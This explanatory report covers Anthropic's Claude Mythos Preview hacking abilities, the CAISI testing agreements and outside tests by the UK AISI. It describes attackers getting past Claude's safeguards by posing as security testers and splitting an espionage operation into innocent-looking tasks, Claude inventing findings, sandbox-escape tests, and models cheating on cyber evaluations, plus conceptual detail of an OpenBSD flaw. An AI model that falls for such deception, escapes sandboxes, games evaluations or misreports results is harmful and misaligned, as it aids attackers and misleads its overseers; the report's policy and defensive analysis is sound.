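# Anthropic's Mythos model, the alarm over AI hacking, and the May 2026 CAISI testing agreements

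## How the US government tested AI models before Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. On 5 May three competitors, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examine their new models before release. Press accounts such as California Insider's *Google, Microsoft, xAI Will Allow Government to Vet New AI Models* reported the agreements alongside a surge of concern that followed Anthropic's announcement. The Reuters reporters Rozen and Soni also described alarmed officials, but they noted that the agreements fulfilled a pledge from July 2025, more than eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

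The testing began in 2024. By the spring of 2026, CAISI had been examining unreleased models from two companies for well over a year, under agreements that neither company was legally required to keep.

### The security terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. Suppose the front door of a block of flats has a lock that springs open if someone lifts the handle while turning it. That defect is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider do something the lock should prevent. If the lock's maker doesn't know about the defect, it is a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. An exploit is a way to use the flaw to get in, such as the exact hand movement that works every time or a tool made for the job. Software differs mainly in scale, because a flaw in a popular program exists on millions of machines at once, and an attacker with a working exploit can try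 it on many of them remotely.

An AI model that can find security flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. Developers therefore add safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those that seem to target someone else's computer systems, and use filters to block such requests. These safeguards don't remove the model's ability to find flaws.

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to the public. An outside examiner gives the model a set of hacking tasks and sees which ones it can complete. The examiner learns most if the developer first turns off the model's refusals, since otherwise a failure might mean only that the model declined to try. CAISI works this way where it can. It wrote in NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently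 supply it with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Biden signed an executive order on AI in the autumn of 2023, and that November the Commerce Department opened the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its measurement and standards agency. NIST mostly publishes voluntary guidance for companies. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a staff background paper for a January 2026 hearing, notes that NIST's main earlier work on AI, a framework for managing AI risks, was also voluntary.

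The institute announced its first agreements with developers on 29 August 2024, with Anthropic and with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding setting a framework for the institute to receive its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on how to measure a model's abilities and dangers, and how to reduce the dangers. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

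A memorandum of understanding records what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the companies' two memoranda with the institute as not legally binding, so a company that held back a model would have broken its word but not the law. NIST did not specify in its announcement how many days before release the institute would get a model, or what would happen if the testers found something alarming. The companies still seemed glad to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by SC Media that it was important for such testing to happen "at the national level". That perhaps hints at one attraction, since a single federal tester is easier to deal with than several state ones.

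Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025 and rescinded Biden's executive order. The institute that had grown out of the order remained in place, and on 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had for too long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits.

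The duties listed beneath that complaint were much less dramatic. CAISI would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that might endanger national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would compare American systems with those of adversaries and search the foreign ones for backdoors, hidden ways in that a maker leaves for later use. It would draw on the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies for this work. Lutnick also gave it a diplomatic job that was not in NIST's 2024 description of the institute, which was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

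Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's reading fits the record on hacking better, because Lutnick put cybersecurity first among his examples, the voluntary agreements stayed in place, and testing continued. Carvao has the stronger case on the other risks that "safety" had covered in 2024, because Lutnick's examples don't obviously include dangers that nobody can yet demonstrate.

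NIST reported in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) that CAISI and AISI had found security problems in both companies' advanced systems, and that the companies had since published accounts of the improvements they made as a result. These problems were weaknesses in the AI systems themselves. Measuring how well an AI system can break into other people's systems requires a separate test, and Mythos would raise concerns about that ability.

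The other work was CAISI's published evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI needed no agreement for it because DeepSeek puts its models online for anyone to download. American companies mostly keep their best models on their own servers, so outside testers can evaluate those models before release only if the developer gives them access.

### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's statement, the White House published a national AI strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Most of it concerns building AI faster, through less regulation, more data centres and more exports. In a passage on testing near the end, archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and named cyberattacks along with chemical, biological, radiological,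 nuclear and explosive weapons. It justified starting with American models on the grounds that the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its own models are "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" before long.

Following that argument, the first recommendation is to evaluate "frontier AI systems for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". (Frontier models or systems are the most capable general-purpose ones at a given time.) The White House put CAISI in the lead, with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyber risks. It also wanted CAISI to examine foreign AI in American critical infrastructure for backdoors, recruit leading AI researchers, and build national security tests and keep them current.

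Under other chapters of the plan, CAISI was also to help federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems, hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year, study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and join a research programme on how models work inside and how to control them. This was a lot of work for a small office, and Gold reported in *'It feels like early COVID'* (CNN, August 2026) that CAISI had roughly 30 staff and under $15 million in annual funding. AISI, its British counterpart, had three times the staff and a much larger budget.

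Rozen and Soni called the testing passage a pledge, which is a little stronger than the plan's wording. The passage appears under "Recommended Policy Actions", with no deadline and no company named, and "in partnership with" leaves developers free to decline. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on evaluations first among things to be excited about, but added that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency decisions. Still, the passage shows that well before Mythos, the administration had stated in writing that it intended to test frontier models for hacking ability, with CAISI in charge. It is less clear how much this counts against Mythos as the cause of the May agreements.

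### The renegotiated agreements

The two 2024 agreements also changed at some point, but very little about this is public. In its announcement of 5 May 2026, CAISI mentioned that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson told reporters the same day that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding).

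CAISI did not say when the new versions were agreed or which clauses changed. The reference to the Action Plan suggests that the talks ended after July 2025, which leaves a window of more than nine months, most of it before Mythos. The best guess is that the new versions follow Lutnick's list, with national security replacing the broader "safety" of 2024. They may also go beyond the list, because Lutnick had spoken only of unclassified evaluations, while CAISI said in May that its agreements support testing in classified settings. The wording doesn't make clear whether that applies to the older partners or only to the three new ones.

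While the Commerce Department was testing Anthropic's models, the Defense Department was trying to stop using them. Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in two lawsuits over whether the department could declare it a supply-chain risk. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) suggested that the dispute might complicate any testing agreement with the Commerce Department, but the spokesperson's statement to Axios indicates that the agreement survived.

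CAISI also said on 5 May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total seems to combine tests done before and after release, and CAISI didn't break it down by company or type of risk. It shows that testing was routine by then, but not how often CAISI saw a model early enough for its findings to affect the release.

### What CAISI could not do

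CAISI had no power to demand a model from a developer or to block a release. Congress had never passed a law creating it. One commerce secretary had set it up and another had rewritten its mission, so a later secretary could presumably close it.

Some members of Congress wanted to change this. The House Science Committee had approved a bill in 2024 to authorise a similar centre. In January 2026 Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the committee's research subcommittee, said that a forthcoming bill, the Great American AI Act, would establish CAISI in law. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported CAISI's mission at the time but stopped short of saying that Congress should write it into law, IAPP reported. A draft of the bill would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop, roughly seven times what CAISI had. The money would have paid for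 more and better tests, but the duties FedScoop listed were to evaluate AI systems, monitor progress and write voluntary guidelines, and did not include requiring companies to submit to testing.

The law firm Haug Partners, discussing a voluntary scheme that Trump set up in June 2026, thought that the president might lack the power to compel companies to take part without new legislation.

The developer therefore controlled nearly every step. It decided whether to sign an agreement, when to hand over a model, and whether to remove the safeguards first. After CAISI tested the model and reported its findings, the developer decided what to fix and when to release it. If CAISI had concluded that a model was dangerous and the developer had disagreed, CAISI could have done little more than warn the rest of the government.

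Such a warning might have had consequences. The Action Plan encouraged regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, and Insurance Journal raised the possibility that wider testing could lead to enforcement of existing laws. The Commerce Department also had blunter tools, such as the export controls it would use against Anthropic later in 2026. But none of these was a procedure for deciding whether a new model should be released. Gold wrote that no AI oversight system was in place when Mythos arrived in April.

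CAISI's reach was also narrow. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were the only large American developers with announced agreements. Anthropic, whose model caused the alarm, had had one since August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI and Meta had announced none, though they may have had private arrangements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May. Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, in April without an agreement, and in late June Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* (2026) still described it as the only major American developer without one.

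## What Anthropic announced about Mythos in April 2026

Hackers were using AI models, including Anthropic's own, well before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude models write and run programs on their own, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it.

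The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be running security tests for legitimate firms and by splitting the operation into small technical jobs that each looked innocent. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check everything. Most of their tools were ordinary ones that security testers also use. At that stage, AI seems to have added more to the speed and scale of attacks than to the attackers' skills.

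By early 2026 AI models could also find unknown flaws in well-tested software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time, found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

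Anthropic then tested whether Opus 4.6 could write exploits for the flaws it had found. The company spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and only two worked. Those two worked only in a test set-up that lacked some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code from reaching the rest of the computer. In its post of 6 March, Anthropic concluded that the model was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", which gave defenders the advantage. It added that the gap was unlikely to last very long. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos since 24 February, which probably informed this warning.

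### The leak and the private warnings

The public learned of Mythos by accident. On 26 March, Nolan reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of the model publicly accessible, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files linked to its blog (*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, 2026). Nolan explained in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) that Anthropic's website software made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Apparently nobody had. Anthropic blamed "human error" and denied that its AI tools were involved.

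In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, and it planned to give defenders early access as a head start. It said the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. When Nolan asked about the draft, a spokesperson confirmed that the company was testing a new model, called it "a step change", and said the company was being cautious about its release because it was so capable.

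Anthropic had settled on the main points of its April announcement, including the plan to serve defenders first, before there was any public alarm. That counts against the idea that it made up the danger afterwards to suit the headlines. But the draft was laid out as a product launch, and a company's claim that its own unreleased product is far ahead of everyone else's isn't strong evidence.

Three days after the leak, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Axios didn't name the officials or quote the warnings, and it relied on unnamed people who knew about the coming models. On 10 April, Fortune (2026), citing Axios, put the warnings at least a month earlier. If that's right, Anthropic was warning some officials in early March, at about the time it was telling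 the public that defenders had the advantage.

### How Anthropic searched for flaws

On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders, and published a technical post and a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and risks. The technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), describes the search method, which is simple.

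The researchers put the program they wanted to examine and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment with no internet connection. They ran Mythos Preview there through Claude Code, gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program," and left it to work on its own. Typically the model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again if it was wrong. It finished either by reporting that it had found nothing or by writing up a flaw, with a demonstration exploit and instructions for reproducing it.

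The researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel and told each one to concentrate on a different file, because repeating this hundreds of times without changing it would have kept producing the same flaw. They had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting. A file that only defined fixed values would get a 1, while one that processed raw data from the internet or checked who was logging in might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files and worked down.

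Last, the researchers gave each report to a fresh copy of Mythos Preview and asked it to confirm that the flaw was "real and interesting". This step filtered out reports of flaws that were real but would affect almost nobody. Human contractors then checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the maintainers responsible for fixing the software.

Most of the flaws that the post describes are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes parts of the computer's memory that it shouldn't. These are easy to verify because an automatic tool can monitor the program as it runs and flag the error when it happens. All 112 Firefox reports that Opus 4.6 had produced described real errors. There's no equally good check for logic errors, where the program runs smoothly but does something its designers didn't intend, such as letting a stranger log in as an administrator. Carlini and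 colleagues reported many of those too, but acknowledged that they couldn't confirm them as reliably.

Anthropic had two practical reasons for looking for new flaws in real software. First, the older tests had become too easy. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks (in which the model must break into a target system to retrieve a hidden string), Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran in each of ten attempts. Second, the model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found, but it may have read about a known one during training. In a few of the tests on known Linux flaws, it did refer to published attack guides.

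Two other claims in the post helped greatly to spread the alarm. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one by morning. They also wrote that Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained Mythos Preview for hacking, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Every leading AI company is trying to make the same improvements, so if the second claim is right, rivals would eventually get the hacking ability too, even if they didn't want it.

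### The test results

The most quoted result comes from a repeat of the March experiment. Mozilla had by then released Firefox 148, which fixed the flaws, so Anthropic turned the previous version, Firefox 147, into a standard test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the design. The model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered and had to develop an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another folder, which code on a web page can't normally do. It made five attempts from each category, 250 in all.

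Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 other cases. Its success rate was about 72%, compared with less than 1% for Opus 4.6, which had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two flaws, whichever crash they started from. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. As in March, the test left out the sandbox, so it measured how well a model can turn a known crash into an attack on one part of a browser. Critics soon pointed out that taking over a real user's computer would require more than that.

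The second test, which Anthropic regularly runs on its models, covers about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points where the programs take in outside data. Anthropic grades the worst crash the model causes on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5. Opus 4.6 and its smaller sibling Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times, and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It reached tier 5 on ten separate targets, all with the latest fixes installed.

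Mythos Preview improved much more in the top tier than in the lower ones. It caused a little more than twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, a solid but not shocking improvement. The difference was similar on CyberGym, a test in which the model has to reproduce a known flaw from a rough description, where Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. The big jump was in exploitation, where the older models had never got past tier 3. Their weakness there had reassured Anthropic in March. Mythos Preview had only ten successes in 7,000 attempts, but that rate can be enough for an attacker who is able to keep trying.

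Anthropic also tested the model on flaws that were already public. Many computers go weeks or months without security updates, and an update shows attackers where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write an exploit succeeded. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The researchers estimated that such work had historically taken a skilled person days or weeks per flaw.

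Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It could get full control only by starting from an ordinary account on the same machine and chaining flaws together. But in FreeBSD, another operating system, it found a 17-year-old flaw and, with no human help after the first request, wrote an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of a server.

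The claim that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of high- and critical-severity flaws has weaker support. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of its reports by then. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that result to the unreviewed reports, and said so. But Anthropic sent its most serious findings to the contractors, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

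Agreement about severity also doesn't show how often the model reported a flaw in code that was fine. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) raised this objection, and pointed out that similar models which catch nearly every real flaw also tend to report plausible but nonexistent ones in code that has already been corrected. Anthropic published better figures in a 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of 1,752 reports the model had rated high or critical, reviewers found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were that serious. False alarms were a smaller problem than the critics had feared, but the April estimate of severity looks too high.

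### The OpenBSD flaw

The flaw that made headlines was in OpenBSD, a free operating system common in firewalls and routers. Its developers are known for their attention to security, but the flaw had been in their code for 27 years.

It concerned how OpenBSD handles data lost in transit. Computers send data over the internet in numbered pieces, and some get lost. Since 1998 OpenBSD has had a feature that lets the receiving computer report which ranges of data have arrived, so the sender can resend only what is missing. The sender keeps a list of the gaps and updates it with each new report.

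Mythos Preview found two mistakes in the code that manages this list. First, the code checked that the end of a reported range made sense but didn't check the start, which was normally harmless. Second, if a single report closed the only gap on the list and opened a new one, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and the machine crashed. A careful programmer could have noticed the second mistake and still dismissed it, because the crash could happen only if one number was both lower than a certain value and higher than another, larger one.

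For ordinary numbers that's impossible. But the computer stores these numbers with a fixed number of digits, so they wrap round like the mileage counter in an old car. Its way of comparing them works only when they are fairly close together. The missing check on the start of the range let in numbers so far away that both comparisons could come out true. Each mistake looked safe by itself, so reviewers had to connect the two to see the danger. *OpenBSD 7.9*, Plura's article for the German technology site heise, notes that automatic tests that feed random data to a program were unlikely to help, because they would have had to hit on a number about two billion away from the normal range.

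An attacker who knew about the flaw could have crashed any OpenBSD machine that accepted connections, and crashed it again each time it restarted. The flaw didn't let anyone steal data or take control. OpenBSD (2026) dated its three-line fix 25 March, the day before the leak, and listed it as a reliability fix. It described the problem in one line, saying that invalid packets "could crash the kernel". Plura doubted that anyone had ever used the flaw, but called it an impressive find.

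Anthropic ran its search on OpenBSD a thousand times, for a total of under $20,000, and got several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues noted that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The real cost of finding it was therefore closer to $20,000, which is still little money for a government or a well-organised criminal group. The flaw was the most serious one that the thousand runs found in OpenBSD, which reflects rather well on the operating system's security.

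### What outsiders could check

The OpenBSD flaw was unusual because anyone could examine it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Publishing the others would have helped attackers exploit them, so Anthropic followed the industry's normal practice of telling maintainers privately and giving them time to fix the flaws. Outsiders could study the flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD, one in the video software FFmpeg, and a few more, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the exploits against every major web browser and for nearly everything else.

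Anthropic tried to reduce this problem with hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash or later produce a different document with the same hash. On 7 April, Anthropic published the hashes of 15 reports and exploits. It promised to release each document once the maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to them. Anyone could then calculate the document's hash and check whether it matched the published one.

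This prevented Anthropic from waiting for somebody else to discover an impressive flaw and then claiming to have already known about it. But until Anthropic released the documents, nobody else could know whether they contained anything important. Carlini and colleagues conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty". The 15 documents also covered only a tiny part of the thousands of flaws that Anthropic said it had found.

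Fixes have been slow since then. By 2 November, Anthropic counted 629 flaws fixed out of the 5,087 it had reported to maintainers of open-source software.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic responded to the danger by letting selected defenders use the model first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners. Most were large technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Some of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Google and Microsoft therefore had direct experience of Mythos when they signed testing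 agreements with CAISI less than a month after the announcement. The third company to sign, xAI, wasn't among the named partners.

The partners were to use Mythos Preview on their own systems and on widely used open-source software. They could look for flaws in code, examine finished programs without the source code, and stage practice break-ins. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this work. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, since volunteers maintain much of that software and would have to handle many more reports.

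Anthropic applied different safeguards to the partners. It monitored their use for signs of misuse but did not set its filters to block anything, because a defender testing a system often needs the same exploit an attacker would. It relied mainly on choosing trustworthy users and on terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually be better suited to run the work.

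Anthropic had also involved governments before the launch. It said in its System Card that it had given the model to outside testers, including unnamed government organisations, to evaluate cyber and other risks. A company official told Axios that Anthropic had been briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). The official wouldn't say whether Anthropic had also briefed the Pentagon.

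### Why Anthropic held the model back

Anthropic's main argument was that defenders needed some time to fix flaws before abilities like Mythos's became widely available. It expected such AI to help defenders more than attackers in the end, and compared it to fuzzers, tools that automatically feed a program random data until it crashes. People had worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws. They did, but software developers now rely on them to find flaws first. In the short term, however, attackers could start using a new model at once, while defenders would need months to fix the flaws it found.

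Anthropic also didn't have safeguards that it trusted for the general public. Questions about security flaws are hard to filter because an honest researcher and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, and hoped to release models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone later.

No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, and a company that judged the same evidence differently could have put the model on sale. Anthropic stated in the System Card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

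The word "withheld" may overstate the decision. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run, so a shortage of computing power may have been part of the reason, and cost may well have made the decision easier. But cost doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted paying partners to security work. A company worried only about cost could have charged a high price and let customers use the model for any purpose.

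Some security experts and open-source developers thought withholding the model was a mistake. Fortune reported their argument that the world would be safer if every defender could use Mythos, not just those Anthropic had chosen. They had a point, because a small project or a local hospital needs secure software as much as Apple does and has far less money to pay for it. But general release would have given the model to attackers while more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. Since finding flaws had become much quicker than fixing them, Anthropic's choice seems the better one for the first few months. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders outside the programme to start with public models such as Opus 4.6, which could already find hundreds of flaws.

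Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that, whatever the right decision was, it was striking how much everyone depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public".

Anthropic didn't expect its restraint to keep such abilities rare for long. In April, Graham predicted that other companies would release comparable models in six to 18 months. Axios reported the same day that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model, which it would also offer only to a small group of companies. By 2 June, Anthropic had narrowed the forecast to six to 12 months for "many other AI companies" in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse. It added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and thought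 that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need access to such tools eventually. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger scheme with three levels of access, to which qualified security professionals could apply.

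## What independent tests and sceptics found

Nearly every figure in the April announcement came from Anthropic. The first detailed outside check came later that month from AISI, the British government's testing body, which had received Mythos Preview before its release. AISI has measured the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models on the same tasks.

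### AISI's tests

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. Capture-the-flag tasks check one skill at a time, and AISI sorts them into four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. It stood out much less on easier tasks, scoring roughly 95% and 85% on the two lowest levels, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI called the capture-the-flag results "continued improvement" and used stronger language about the cyber ranges.

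A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's computer network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so an attacker with more money could presumably get further.

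Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment like that in power plants and factories. The model got stuck in the office network and never reached the equipment, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it handles such equipment.

Neither test network had security staff watching for intruders, and both lacked protective software that many real companies run. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" where the attacker already has a way into the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

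Anthropic included a similar account from an unnamed outside tester in its system card. An early version of the model had completed a simulated attack on a corporate network but failed on an industrial one. The same tester checked whether the model could break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer. The model was very good at escaping through known flaws and careless settings, but it found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. This tempers the more excited accounts of Mythos, because it suggests that basic security still worked.

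AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, dated 13 May, reported stronger results from a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model saved later in its development. The newer checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. No model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Luck could explain part of the gap between six and three because ten attempts is a small sample, but the success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests that the newer checkpoint is more capable than GPT-5.5.

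The two versions caused much confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that Project Glasswing's members had received the stronger version on 7 April. AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model those members were using.

AISI also estimated how fast models across the field were improving. It assigned each of its smaller tasks the time a human expert would need, then calculated how long a task each model could complete with 80% reliability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could complete tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded even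 that faster trend by a wide margin.

AISI couldn't say how far above, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also had few timings of human experts on those six tasks and relied heavily on estimates. It left open whether the two models' results were the start of a new trend or a one-off jump.

In July AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which makes every score from this kind of test harder to interpret. A model that reaches the hidden string by a route the designers didn't intend may lack the skill they meant to measure, though a real attacker would also be willing to use such a shortcut.

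### Whether CAISI tested Mythos

Given its agreement with Anthropic, CAISI may well have been one of the unnamed government organisations that tested Mythos Preview before launch. But it doesn't appear to have published any evaluation of the model or said publicly whether it made one.

CAISI did publish results on Chinese models that summer. CAISI (2026) assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. But an American company that hands over an unreleased model may expect the findings to stay private.

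So the most detailed public government evidence about Mythos came from the UK. A CAISI test could still have informed US officials privately, though Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described the centre as only "peripherally involved" in the administration's later decision to put export controls on the model.

### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

The most widely quoted objection to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the code to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, which let a stranger take complete control of a server. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic charged Glasswing members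 $25 for the same amount of input. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model produced a full explanation, another came close, and a third classified the code as secure.

But these models didn't have to search for anything, because Fort had cut the faulty function out of the program and told them what it did and which value an outsider could control. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026) notes that, in the OpenBSD question, Fort also asked the models to consider what happens when the numbers wrap round. That was an even bigger hint, because wrapping is the heart of that flaw. Fort made clear that the experiment didn't test searching a whole program or building a working exploit, but many people who quoted it didn't make that clear.

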